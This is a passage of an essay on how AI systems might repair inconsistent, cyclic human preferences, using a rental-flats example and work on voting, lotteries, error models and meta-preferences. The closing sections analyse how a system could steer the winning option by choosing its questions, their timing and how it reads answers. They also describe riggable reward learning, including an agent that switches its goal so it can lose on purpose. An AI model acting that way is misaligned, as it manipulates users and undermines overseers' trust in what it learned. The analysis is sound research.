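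Asking the person is more attractive, especially if forcing people to answer caused the inconsistency. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that annotators who provide preference data for language models usually have to pick one of two answers, even if they can't compare them. They may then pick at random and reverse the choice later, so a system that assumes complete preferences would classify them as irrational. Benavoli and colleagues want systems to allow for incomparable options and to defer when uncertain. This seems right for collecting data, but if the person really can't compare the flats, asking them to decide doesn't produce a ranking either.

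### Voting and averaging

An agent could treat the results of several repairs as votes instead of keeping only the safest comparisons. This doesn't resolve a bare cycle. The three minimal repairs are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of them put A over B, two put B over C, and two put C over A, so majority voting gives back the original cycle. The Borda count produces a three-way tie, since each option comes first once, second once and third once.

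Assigning probabilities to the rankings leads to the same problem. If each of the three rankings has a one-third chance of being right, each flat has a one-third chance of being best, and each majority preference has a two-thirds chance of being correct. Eckersley proves that for a cycle of n comparisons, any probabilities over rankings leave at least one comparison with a chance of 1/n or more of being wrong, so no other probabilities could make all three majority preferences more likely to be correct. Unequal probabilities could favour one flat, but somebody would have to supply them.

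Voting among methods works better when the methods use more of the data, but the result depends on which methods get a vote. Counting contradicted choices ranked the flats C, A, B, least squares ranked them C, B, A, and Varian's index, which used the rents, ranked them B, C, A. With one vote each, the majority ranking is C, B, A. But Kemeny's rule, the Houtman–Maks index and the swaps index all count contradicted choices when menus have two options. If these three methods get separate votes, the majority ranking becomes C, A, B. The person's choices don't show whether the three methods should get one vote or three.

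Averaging requires numbers as well as rankings. Suppose the following utilities describe the person's preferences in each mood, including preferences over gambles:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Hurried | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Average after doubling the hurried utilities | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 |

Doubling the hurried utilities does not change what the person would choose in a hurry, since the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. But it changes the best flat from C to B. It has the same effect on the ranking as doubling the weight of the hurried mood, so choosing a common scale also means choosing weights. Scaling the utilities in each mood to run from 0 to 1 assumes that the gap between the best and worst flat matters equally in both moods.

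Averaging is not neutral, even on an agreed scale. If $0 has utility 0 and $5 million has utility 1, the two repairs of the Allais pair put the utility of $1 million on opposite sides of 10/11. If the first repair puts it at 0.95 and the second at 0.5, the average is 0.725, which implies rejecting the certain million, as the second repair does. Keeping the choice of the certain million would require giving the first repair more than 90% of the weight. The compromise also depends on which prizes define the scale. If $0 is 0 and $1 million is 1, averaging the same two utility functions and converting back to the original scale gives about 0.66.

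Eckersley finds a similar problem with formulas that combine ethical objectives. A fixed exchange rate between total and average wellbeing that might seem sensible for today's population could make the average almost irrelevant in a much larger one. Giving the objectives votes in an imagined parliament still requires an exchange rate.

### Choosing at random

A maximal lottery chooses an option at random, using the margins to set the probabilities so that, on average, the person's choices don't favour any other option or lottery over the option it draws. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) describes it as the best strategy in a symmetric game in which each player picks an option and the majority margins are the payoffs. When the preferences form a cycle, the game resembles rock, paper, scissors, except that some wins are worth more than others.

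For the flats, the margins are 0.4 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.8 for C over A. Let p_A, p_B and p_C be the probabilities of picking each flat. The lottery has to break even against all three:

> against A: 0.8p_C − 0.4p_B = 0
>
> against B: 0.4p_A − 0.2p_C = 0
>
> against C: 0.2p_B − 0.8p_A = 0

So p_B is twice p_C, and p_C is twice p_A. Since the probabilities add up to one, the lottery picks A with probability 1/7, B with probability 4/7 and C with probability 2/7.

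The lottery is most likely to pick B, although the minimal repair and least squares both put C first. B loses only to A, and A loses so badly to C that the lottery rarely picks it, which makes B fairly safe. If we used only the winner of each pair and not the margin, each flat would have a probability of 1/3.

Randomising doesn't make the result less sensitive to small changes in the data. B is currently the most likely pick, but if two of the six choices of B over C had gone the other way, C would have beaten both other flats and the lottery would always pick it. The result is also sensitive to the weight on calm choices. B is the most likely pick at every weight that leaves a cycle, with a probability of about 58% just below 5/8, but above 5/8 the lottery always picks C.

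The lottery also gives A one chance in seven, although the person usually chose C over A in both moods. The pooled margins don't show which choices were made in the same mood. A rival rule, random dictatorship, picks a voter at random and takes that voter's favourite. With the two moods as voters, it would pick B or C with equal probability and never A. A maximal lottery that counts each mood's ranking as one vote would never pick A either, but it allows any odds between B and C.

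Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule in a broad class that satisfies two attractive consistency conditions. Under the first, a lottery that two separate groups of voters would both choose must remain a choice when the groups merge. Under the second, adding variants of one option must not change the probabilities of the others. An exact copy of flat B would therefore share B's 4/7 probability and leave the probabilities of A and C unchanged, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model adding a copy of B moved A above B. However, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that near-copies can change a maximal lottery no matter how close they are to the original.

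People may accept a lottery more readily for some decisions than for others. Brandl and colleagues suggest using one to choose where coworkers have lunch or which song a radio station plays next, since frequent repetition averages out the luck. They also point out that the probabilities can be shares of time or money. Somebody could eat 4/7 of their lunches at one café, but they will probably sign only one lease this year, and it is hard to justify giving them a one-in-seven chance of the flat they rejected nine times out of ten.

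*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes maximal lotteries as a target for aligning language models. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method, already aims at something close to this. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that the method works without a reward score and trains a model to produce responses that people prefer to those of competing models, usually earlier versions of itself. For one prompt and a finite list of responses, its ideal result is the maximal lottery. In practice, developers penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, so the final probabilities of the responses also depend on that reference model.

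No utility function over the flats explains why an agent should use these particular odds. An expected-utility maximiser would mix the three flats only if they had the same utility, and then every other mixture, including A for certain, would be just as good. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) uses a more general function φ(p, q), which measures how strongly lottery p beats lottery q. Its only symmetry requirement is that φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q), so it can represent a cycle. Adding the independence axiom forces φ(p, q) to equal u(p) − u(q) for some ordinary utility function u, which rules out cycles.

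When only two flats are available, a maximal lottery always picks the majority winner. The agent therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, which exposes it to Gustafsson's money pump.

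## Arguments that one repair is the right one

Voting, averaging and lotteries all require someone to make decisions, such as which methods get a vote. Those decisions would be unnecessary if one repair were correct and the others were mistakes. Philosophers and economists have given several reasons to think one repair is correct, but a short proof shows that such a reason can't always come from a person's comparisons alone.

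### The symmetry proof

Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and we know nothing else about the options. Now rename them, so that A becomes B, B becomes C and C becomes A:

| Original preference | After renaming |
|---|---|
| A over B | B over C |
| B over C | C over A |
| C over A | A over B |

The right-hand column contains the same three preferences as the left-hand one, so the renaming leaves the cycle unchanged.

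If A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, no rule that uses only these comparisons and treats the names as arbitrary labels can strictly rank the three options. Under such a rule, renaming the options in the input just renames them in the output. If the rule ranks the options A, B, C, then renaming A to B, B to C, and C to A must change the ranking to B, C, A. But this renaming leaves the set of comparisons unchanged, so the ranking must also stay A, B, C, which is a contradiction. Every other strict ranking fails in the same way, because the renaming always puts a different option on top.

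The rule can still declare a tie, return no ranking, or return several rankings. If it returns several, they must be the three minimal repairs, their reverses, or all six. If it picks one ranking at random, each option must have a one-third chance of coming first.

The same argument applies to any record that stays the same under a renaming that moves at least one option, because such a renaming changes every strict ranking. If there are only three or four options and the person has a strict preference between each pair, minimal repairs tie only when the record has this kind of symmetry.

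Most records have no such symmetry. The pooled choices between the flats lack it because the margins differ. Several rules that ignore the flats' names each return a single ranking for them, but the rankings differ. Counting contradicted choices gives C, A, B, and least squares gives C, B, A.

An argument for one repair needs more than the person's comparisons. It might be based on how much the repair changes those comparisons, a theory of how people make mistakes, what the person would want on reflection, the person's own views about conflicts among their preferences, or the demands of rationality.

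### Changing as little as possible

The usual argument for a minimal repair is that an outsider should overrule as little as possible of what the person chose. Which repair is minimal depends on how one measures change. Each of the three flats came first under at least one of the measures economists use, so anyone who favours the least change also has to defend a measure.

Apesteguia and Ballester defend their repair with seven axioms. They prove that an index of inconsistency satisfies all seven if and only if it is a positive multiple of the swaps index, which counts the better options a person passed over.

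| Axiom | What it requires | A possible reason to refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | a small change in the frequencies changes the score only slightly | a first mistake might matter more than later ones |
| Rationality | the score is zero exactly when one strict ranking explains every choice | somebody who likes two options equally, and picks each half the time, counts as inconsistent |
| Concavity | pooling two records never gives a score below the average of their separate scores | none that is obvious |
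| Piecewise linearity | the possible records divide into as many regions as there are rankings, and mixing two records from one region averages their scores | some records may be too inconsistent to go with any ranking |
| Ordinal consistency | the cost of a small mistake depends only on how the ranking orders the options on that menu | taking the worst flat over the best seems worse than confusing two neighbours |
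| Disjoint composition | picking an option from a large menu costs as much as picking it from two smaller menus that divide up the other options | one decision may contain only one mistake |
| Neutrality | renaming the options doesn't change the score | the analyst may know something relevant about the options |

The first four axioms let the analyst give each kind of mistake any positive weight, and the last three make the weights equal. The Houtman–Maks index, the smallest share of choices one has to discard to make the rest consistent, violates only one of the seven axioms, disjoint composition. Anyone who thinks a decision contains at most one mistake can therefore keep the other six and use that index instead.

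Dropping a single axiom can change the ranking of the flats. Suppose we drop ordinal consistency and count a choice as two errors if the person took the flat ranked last over the flat ranked first. The ranking C, A, B then has 16 errors and C, B, A has 15, so C, B, A becomes the best repair. If we instead drop neutrality and weight the errors by rent, as Varian's index does, the best repair is B, C, A.

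One can reasonably reject these axioms. Giving extra weight to a larger mistake is at least as natural as using equal weights, and Apesteguia and Ballester themselves suggest both alternatives for analysts who know something about the options or about how much the positions in a ranking matter.

Piecewise linearity is a more serious problem for using the theorem to argue for a repair. Apesteguia and Ballester find the axiom attractive partly because it links every record, even a very inconsistent one, to a ranking. Someone who doubts that there is always a right ranking behind inconsistent choices won't accept that link as a premise.

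Nor can the axioms break the tie in the bare cycle, since neutrality is one of them.

Even with an agreed measure of closeness, the case for least change rests partly on the assumption that the person's choices were mostly good. Otherwise, the closest ranking is not a good guide to their welfare. Apesteguia and Ballester say that a high inconsistency score may call for more caution in judging the person's welfare.

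### A true ranking hidden by mistakes

On one such view, the person has a coherent ranking but sometimes makes mistakes when choosing, so the right repair is the one that recovers that ranking.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the swaps index recovers the true ranking, P, under a fairly weak condition. Whenever P puts x above y, the person must pick x at least as often as y across all the menus that contain both, and strictly more often if they ever face the two alone. Then no ranking has fewer errors than P, and if every possible menu appears in the record, every other ranking has more.

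The proof corrects a wrong ranking one swap at a time. In any ranking other than P, some pair of neighbours is in the wrong order. Swapping them affects only the choices in which both were available and the person picked one of the two. Since the person picked the better one at least as often as the other, the swap can't add errors. Repeating this eventually produces P.

The condition holds in several standard models of error:

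- In random utility models, the person adds a random amount to each option's true value and picks the highest total.
- In tremble models, they usually pick the best option but sometimes overlook it and take another.
- In models of costly control, they could choose more accurately but sometimes find it isn't worth the effort.

The condition can fail when people don't notice every option. For example, someone who always picks the best flat they have noticed will rarely pick an excellent one on the last page of the listings. Even when the condition holds, Houtman–Maks, Varian's index and Afriat's index can all miss the true ranking.

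For the flats, the condition requires the better flat to win the majority of choices in each pair. The pooled majorities form a cycle, so no ranking meets the condition and the theorem doesn't apply. This limits the theorem's use as an argument for repairing cycles. If the condition holds, the better option in each pair has at least as many wins, so anyone can read the ranking from the totals.

A defender of a single repair can reply that the cycle arose by chance because the record contains only thirty choices. The defender can assume that the person has one fixed ranking and picks the higher-ranked flat two-thirds of the time in every pair. If all six rankings were equally plausible beforehand, the record would make C > A > B 75% likely, B > C > A 19% likely and C > B > A 5% likely, which supports C > A > B as the right repair.

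But it depends on the model of error. The Bradley–Terry model is a random utility model in which mistakes become rarer as the gap in value grows, and its best fit ranks the flats C, B, A. The theorem covers both models, so with enough data from a person who fits either one, the swaps index would recover the true ranking. With thirty choices, the two models yield different rankings. The record is about twice as probable under the constant error rate as under the best Bradley–Terry fit, which is too small a difference to decide between them.

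Both models also assume that the person has only one ranking. The best single ranking explains 20 of the 30 choices, while giving each mood its own ranking explains 26. This comparison favors the model with two rankings, which has more freedom to fit the data, but the choices hardly look like those of someone with one ranking who sometimes makes mistakes.

### Separating goals from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more observation would not eventually show what a person wants and how they go wrong.

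They explain behaviour with a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The pair fits a person's behaviour π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so no further observation could help.

Without assumptions about the planner, this behaviour fits every reward function R, because one can always pick a planner that ignores R and produces the person's policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

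Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are about as simple as possible:

| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| nothing | they behave as they do regardless of what they want |
| exactly the actions they take | they always take the action they want most at that moment |
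| to avoid exactly the actions they take | they always take the action they want least at that moment |

Given any explanation that fits, a short program can compute the person's behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function. Another short program can turn that behaviour into any of the explanations in the table. Each explanation in the table therefore needs at most slightly more code than the simplest explanation that fits.

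We can also take a sensible explanation and reverse both everything the person wants and the planner, so that the planner pursues the opposite of what it receives. The behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

These proofs assume a programming language that can express the steps briefly. One could design a strange language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but that would build the answer into the language.

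Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that sensible explanations are considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of somebody's biases would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. What people judge irrational also varies between cultures, and one person's judgements change with the order of questions. Their claim seems plausible, but the reversed explanation is a problem however complex the sensible one is.

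The flats example has the same ambiguity. The person may want C most and choose badly in a hurry, or want B most and talk themselves out of it when calm. Or they may want B in a hurry and C when calm, as in the table's second row, in which case nothing needs repair. The theorem about the swaps index excludes the reversed explanation by assuming that people choose better options more often, an assumption that almost everyone would accept but that can't be learned from the choices.

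### Assumptions about error

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring what people want. They cite our frequent agreement about each other's goals and mistakes as evidence that people share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A repair could build in such assumptions, and researchers have worked out how much various assumptions would achieve.

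An observer who makes only weak assumptions about how a person chooses may be able to infer very little about their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer watching somebody who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner's regret vanishes over time, they can identify the learner's preferred action in each situation but in general can't infer anything about how the other actions compare. If they instead assume that the learner picks better actions exponentially more often, they can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the learner visits each situation.

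Other assumptions fix the zero of the scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewards can be identified exactly if some known way of acting has an expected reward of zero in every situation. An analyst could use this condition if they knew, say, that doing nothing had zero value for the person, but the person's choices don't show that either.

A more empirical approach is to study people's mistakes on tasks where the goal is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes methods that use such tasks to estimate how reliably people choose or what they believe about their surroundings. In one driving study, researchers estimated people's expertise by assuming that nobody wants to hit obstacles.

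An analyst could similarly offer the person pairs of identical flats at different rents. Suppose the person picks the more expensive one 5% of the time when calm and 30% when hurried. If these slip rates also apply to the real choices, a calm choice is about 3.5 times as informative as a hurried one. Calm choices then get a weight of 0.78, which is enough to remove the cycle and give the ranking C, A, B.

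This seems the most promising way to justify a particular repair, because the analyst measures the error instead of guessing it. The analyst must still assume that haste affects choices between different flats only by adding the same kind of slip. If haste also changes what the person cares about, testing them with flats that are identical except for rent would not reveal it, because a lower rent is better whether or not they are rushed.

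Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a broader assumption called resource rationality, on which many apparent biases are sensible uses of limited time and attention, as when habits save planning. This is a reason to reject the reversed explanation, since working hard to get what one least wants is a poor use of limited thought. They suggest that the assumption may avoid the problem that defeats simplicity, and they also like that it gives more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation.

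Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this idea and thought it would be extremely hard to carry out. They also worried that it might treat evolution's goals as the person's own. It might not settle which flat the person prefers either, because the hurried choice of B may be resource-rational too.

### What the person would endorse

Another answer is that the right ranking is the one the person would endorse if they were better informed. This applies the view that what is good for a person is what an idealised version of them would want.

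Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends the view against a challenge from David Enoch. In Enoch's main example, it makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch before checking the time because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to improve it. Enoch argues that correcting a person's desires likewise makes sense if they are a way of detecting what is good for that person. If the desires themselves make things good, it is unclear why corrected desires should count for more than actual ones.

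Enoch considers other ways of justifying the corrections. One is that corrected desires may give more plausible verdicts about what is good for people, but many theories could do that, and choosing one for its verdicts looks ad hoc. Another is that we try to imagine options fully before trusting our desires. Enoch thinks we do this because we implicitly believe there are independent facts about value to discover. His argument doesn't affect philosophers who openly set out to revise that ordinary belief.

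Sobel replies that the corrections track independent facts about what the options are like, not about their value. To find out which ice cream somebody likes best, an experimenter might have them cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time and vary the order. These steps help the person taste each flavour accurately. They don't presuppose that one flavour is really the best for that person, and the experimenter needn't have an answer in mind.

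According to Sobel, a desire based on a false picture isn't fully a desire for the thing itself. Somebody who wants to marry their high-school sweetheart, unaware that the two of them are incompatible, wants the marriage they imagine. Sobel also denies that people who base value on desire should start by favouring actual desires. For example, a parent who says "try it, you might like it" isn't imposing an alien value on the child.

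This seems a good answer to the objection that informed desires are arbitrary. It would justify visiting the flats, timing the commute and spending a night on each street before deciding. Like Bernheim's definition of a mistake, it would also discount a hurried choice based on a false belief about the commute.

Accuracy about the options gives much less reason to remove a cycle that survives full information than one that rests on a mistake. A coffee drinker who prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one may know exactly how each cup tastes. In that case, correcting false beliefs about the cups won't end the conflict. More reflection might, and students do often rank options after seeing that their choices form a cycle. But if several well-informed ways of reflecting lead to different rankings, accuracy about the options doesn't favour one of them.

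Full information may be impossible. Sobel had earlier pointed out that nobody can accurately compare all their possible first kisses, because after the first few they can no longer experience one as a person who has never been kissed. Some experiences change the person who must judge the next one, so even a perfect procedure for sampling experiences has to pick an order.

The dispute also continued: Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, answered Sobel and maintained the challenge.

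### Using the person's own meta-preferences

If nobody else has the authority to settle conflicts among a person's preferences, perhaps the person's own meta-preferences should settle them. A meta-preference, such as a wish to be less swayed by haste, is a preference about one's own preferences or about how to settle conflicts among them.

Stuart Armstrong has proposed a way to build a utility function from inconsistent human preferences. It starts with partial preferences, such as wishing to be rich instead of poor. In each, a person uses their own mental model of the world to compare situations that differ in one respect. The preference has a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it.

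Mental models are part of the brain's internal workings, so the result about behaviour doesn't rule out learning them. Treating them as the person's preferences is still a normative assumption, as Armstrong says.

The construction then goes roughly as follows:

1. Find the person's partial preferences, including the ones they would form if asked short hypothetical questions that don't push them into an unusual state of mind.
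2. Extend similar ones to situations the person hasn't considered, and put them on a common scale.
3. Combine the meta-preferences, and use the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern.
4. Add up the weighted preferences to get a utility function.

Meta-preferences about the procedure can also change it. For instance, somebody might want simple principles to carry extra weight. Armstrong would use a different formula to combine some preferences about what kind of person to be. The formula depends mostly on the least satisfied preference, so satisfying the others can't easily make up for losing part of one's identity.

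In the flats example, the person's wish not to decide in a hurry might justify halving the weight of their hurried choices. Calm choices would then have two-thirds of the total weight, enough to remove the cycle and rank the flats C, A, B. This argument for C is more attractive than one based on an economist's view of haste, because it relies on the person's own wish.

Armstrong describes the utility function as something the procedure constructs. A person's preferences are contradictory, incomplete and easy to influence, and theories that say a unique true utility function exists don't give an effective way to find it. Armstrong therefore aims for an adequate result, accepts that several steps are somewhat arbitrary, and hopes that different versions would all avoid disasters. This is an argument that a range of repairs might be good enough, rather than that one repair is right.

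Meta-preferences can also conflict. The person who distrusts haste may also want to trust their gut about places to live. If this second wish doubles the weight of the hurried choices, it cancels the first, and the cycle returns.

A person's preferences about how to settle conflicts can also form a cycle. Suppose someone trusts calm thought over a friend's advice, the friend's advice over their gut, and their gut over calm thought. If that is all we know, the symmetry proof applies to these three ways of settling a conflict just as it did to the three flats. Going up another level helps only if the person's views there are coherent.

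Armstrong deals with this by giving the procedure a default. The procedure combines meta-preferences by the standard method, even if some of them are against that method, and orders them so that each can affect only those below it. This ensures that the procedure ends. But the person didn't choose the default, and most people have never thought about how to combine their preferences.

Some preferences also don't fit into any such order. A principle that penalises all simple principles is itself simple, so it would reduce its own weight. Many people would dislike a machine telling them what they really want, whatever the answer was.

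Giving meta-preferences authority is also a problem because people may hold them ignorantly or carelessly. A casual remark about wanting to be more rational shouldn't erase a lifelong attachment. Armstrong agrees that a weak meta-preference needn't defeat a strong ordinary preference. He would also give less weight to bad meta-preferences, which is sensible but requires somebody to decide which ones are bad.

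### What rationality requires

Perhaps the cycle itself is irrational, whatever the person's preferences about it. John Broome's account of rational requirements helps explain why this might be true without favouring any repair.

A requirement of transitivity can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, someone who prefers A to B and B to C is required to prefer A to C. On the wide reading, which Broome favours for requirements of this general kind, rationality forbids preferring A to B, B to C and C to A all at once, and a person can comply by giving up any of the three preferences.

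The narrow reading has strange implications for someone whose preferences already form a cycle. Like the transitivity rule in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, it takes two preferences as given and determines the third, so each pair of preferences in the cycle leads to a different requirement. A person who obeyed all three requirements would prefer A to C, C to B and B to A, the original cycle in reverse. They can escape only by obeying some requirements and not others, and the narrow reading doesn't specify which. The wide reading avoids this problem but permits all three one-step repairs equally.

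Niko Kolodny doubts that we have any reason to be coherent just for the sake of coherence. In his view, we have reasons for particular attitudes. Evidence can be a reason to hold a belief, and a short commute can be a reason to prefer a flat. A conflict between attitudes is a useful warning that at least one of them may lack good support, and we should correct any that does.

On Kolodny's view, the person should reconsider the flats rather than the cycle. If C's short commute outweighs everything that favours B, then C should rank above B, and the person would have had the same reason to rank it there without any cycle. Such reasons could identify one right repair, but the inconsistency would play no part in identifying it.

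The case is harder if B's pleasant street and C's short commute are difficult to compare, so that a person may reasonably prefer either flat. Each preference in the cycle might then be acceptable by itself, and it is less clear what Kolodny could object to in having all three, though the combination still violates Broome's requirement. Neither philosopher gives the person a reason to rank one particular flat first.

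### Doing without a single utility function

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people needn't have a single utility function. Some values are hard to compare. For example, someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom may neither prefer one nor find the two equally good. A procedure that always returns a complete ranking would assign this person a preference they don't have.

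They also argue that preferences come from reasons and values, so a utility function leaves out why somebody prefers one thing to another. Many utility functions are too hard to maximise in practice. Almost any behaviour, including doing nothing, maximises some utility function, so having one is little evidence that an agent is behaving sensibly.

This is a good case against filling every gap, but it doesn't defend cycles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues endorse the weaker requirement that a person's preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that one could fill the gaps to get a complete, coherent ranking. Someone who ranks C above A and leaves B unranked meets this requirement, but someone with the full cycle doesn't, because adding preferences never removes a cycle. The person choosing between flats would still have to give up at least one preference in the cycle, though they wouldn't need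 a complete ranking.

Another suggestion is to require coherence only within a context, much as people have different goals as parents and as workers. The person could then keep a separate ranking for each mood, with no common scale. This works well for decisions that affect only one context, such as what to eat during a rushed lunch. But a lease affects the person in both moods, so choosing one requires some way of weighing the moods against each other.

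The main reply is that agents without a complete ranking are open to exploitation. Suppose somebody can't rank flat B against flat A, whether A costs £900 or £910. They rent A for £900, agree to swap it for B, and later agree to swap B for A at £910. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they end up with the same flat at a higher rent. Gustafsson uses a scheme like this to argue for completeness, and then uses completeness in arguing for the other axioms of expected utility theory.

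Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, citing work by Elliott Thornley and by Petersen, that an agent can avoid the loss by refusing any offer worse than something it has already turned down. After giving up A at £900, the person would refuse A at £910 and keep B. To follow this rule, they have to remember what they gave up, but they don't have to rank A against B.

The drawback is that their choices now depend on the past. A person offered a swap from B to A at £910 may accept it if they have always lived in B, but not if they previously gave up A at £900. This violates a principle that Gustafsson's argument relies on, that a rational choice depends only on what is still possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the principle is less secure than its defenders suppose, because an agent can avoid the loss by breaking it. They also cite work suggesting that competition between traders can protect people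 who don't maximise expected utility.

Accepting the history rule weakens the argument from exploitation even against a strict cycle. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who starts with A, will pay a little to swap it for C. They will then refuse B, because they prefer A to B and have already turned A down, so this series of trades ends after one payment. If they start with C, they end up with B, and if they start with B, they end up with A. The trader can no longer keep taking their money, but the flat they end up with depends on the one they started with.

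## How much freedom is left to an AI system or its designer

Justifying one repair of a bare cycle over the others requires a value judgment or an assumption about people's mistakes. If an AI system does the repairing, its designer supplies part of this in advance by choosing a method and deciding how much weight each context gets. The system supplies more during the conversation, because it may decide what to ask, when and how. It also has to interpret the answers, such as "B, I suppose, if I have to decide today", which a person choosing a flat might say.

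### Getting each flat into first place

With the three flats, these choices are enough to change the winner. The weights in this table assume minimal repair.

| First place | Method | Weight on calm choices | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Afriat's index, tied with B; arrows without margins, in a three-way tie | none | A or B, then B or C; or never asking about C and A |
| B | Varian's index, using the rents | below 3/7 | B or C, then C or A; or asking about B and C three times as often |
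| C | counting contradicted choices; least squares | above 3/7 | C or A, then A or B |

A designer can easily rank B or C first. Ranking A first is harder, because no weighting of the moods does it. Apart from using ties, lotteries or weights invented for the purpose, the designer can put A first only through the choice of questions.

The system can also control the context weight by choosing when to ask questions. Suppose the designer counts all answers equally, but the system asks two questions when the person is in a hurry for every one it asks when the person is calm. Calm answers then make up a third of the record, which is below 3/7, so B comes first.

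Interpretation matters when the margins are small. Under minimal repair, the system can put B first by reinterpreting two answers, but it would have to reinterpret four to put A first, for example four of the nine choices of C over A.

A regulator could inspect the designer's settings before anyone uses the system. The system's questions and interpretations are harder to inspect, because it makes many small decisions about them in every conversation, and each decision might look reasonable by itself.

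### Measuring the latitude

The number of possible rankings is a poor measure of this freedom. The stack of ten three-cycles allowed 59,049 rankings, though only three options could come first. The person cares more about how much they could lose if the system uses one repair instead of another.

Take a set of repairs that somebody could defend. Each repair r gives a utility function u_r, scaled so that the worst option has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. Write x_r for the option that r ranks first. The latitude is the greatest loss, by one repair's utilities, from choosing another repair's favourite:

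> L = the maximum over r and s of u_r(x_r) − u_r(x_s)

In the flats example, suppose the designer has chosen least squares and treats the scores as utilities, but the system decides how often to ask about each pair. The person's tendencies stay the same.

| Questions | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair equally often | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | C |
| B against C four times as often as the others | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | B |
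| C against A never, the others equally often | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | A |

If the system may use only the top two schedules, L is 0.8, because B's utility is 0.8 lower than C's under equal questioning. If it may also leave out the comparison of C with A, L rises to 1, the highest possible value. The system could then give the person the flat that equal questioning ranks last.

Requiring equal questioning would leave the system no freedom except in how it interprets the answers. The designer would still have plenty. For instance, switching to Varian's index would put B first, a loss of 0.8 as measured by the least-squares utilities.

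L is small when the repairs disagree only about options that are nearly equal. It is also usually small when there are few cycles, although methods that add up wins can disagree with the majorities even when there are no cycles. The latitude is probably small for much everyday shopping, because nearly every pair stayed ranked in Bouacida and Martin's grocery data, but they didn't measure losses.

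On the 0-to-1 scale, adding a very bad option makes other losses look smaller. If the list also includes a damp basement that loses every comparison, least squares puts the loss from getting B instead of C at only 0.17, though the person choosing between them is no better off. Measuring losses in money would avoid this problem. If every defensible repair implies that a £10 cut in rent would make up for getting the wrong flat, the choice of repair hardly matters.

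### When a system can steer what it learns

A system with this freedom may have no reason to use it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines when a system would have a reason. The agent in the paper learns its goal while pursuing it, so its actions can affect what it learns.

A goal here is a reward function R, which scores the whole history h of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process gives each goal a probability P(R | h) once the history is complete. The average of the goals, weighted by these probabilities, is the expected goal e(h). The agent's policy π, its rule for choosing actions, affects which histories are likely.

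The process is unriggable if the agent's policy makes no difference to the expected goal:

> Σ_h P(h | π) e(h) is the same for every policy π

This has to hold from every point in the interaction, not only from the start. If it fails anywhere, the process is riggable.

Being uninfluenceable is a stronger property. It requires that facts about the environment μ, which the agent can't change, determine how likely each goal is. The agent's history then only provides evidence about those facts:

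> P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

In the paper's main example, a child decides between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor by asking one parent and adopting the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal, worth 10 to a child who adopts it, while medicine is worth 1. Whether the process is riggable depends on what the child expects the parents to say:

| What the child expects | Learning process | Reason |
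|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with an even chance of either career | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Each parent has an even chance of saying "banker", but the two may disagree |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks the career by picking the parent |

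To see why the process in the middle row is influenceable, suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, banking becomes the goal with certainty, so these facts would have to give banking a probability of 1. If the child asks the father, medicine becomes the goal with certainty, so the same facts would also have to give banking a probability of 0, which is impossible.

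A riggable process can make an agent take an action that is worse under every one of its possible goals. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either goal, and the child knows that she will say "banker". The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from medicine. Armstrong and colleagues prove that agents with unriggable processes never make such a sacrifice, and that every riggable process would lead to one after a suitable relabelling of its goals.

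Unriggable processes also have problems. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can choose to change its goal to making the other side win. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will choose the change, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

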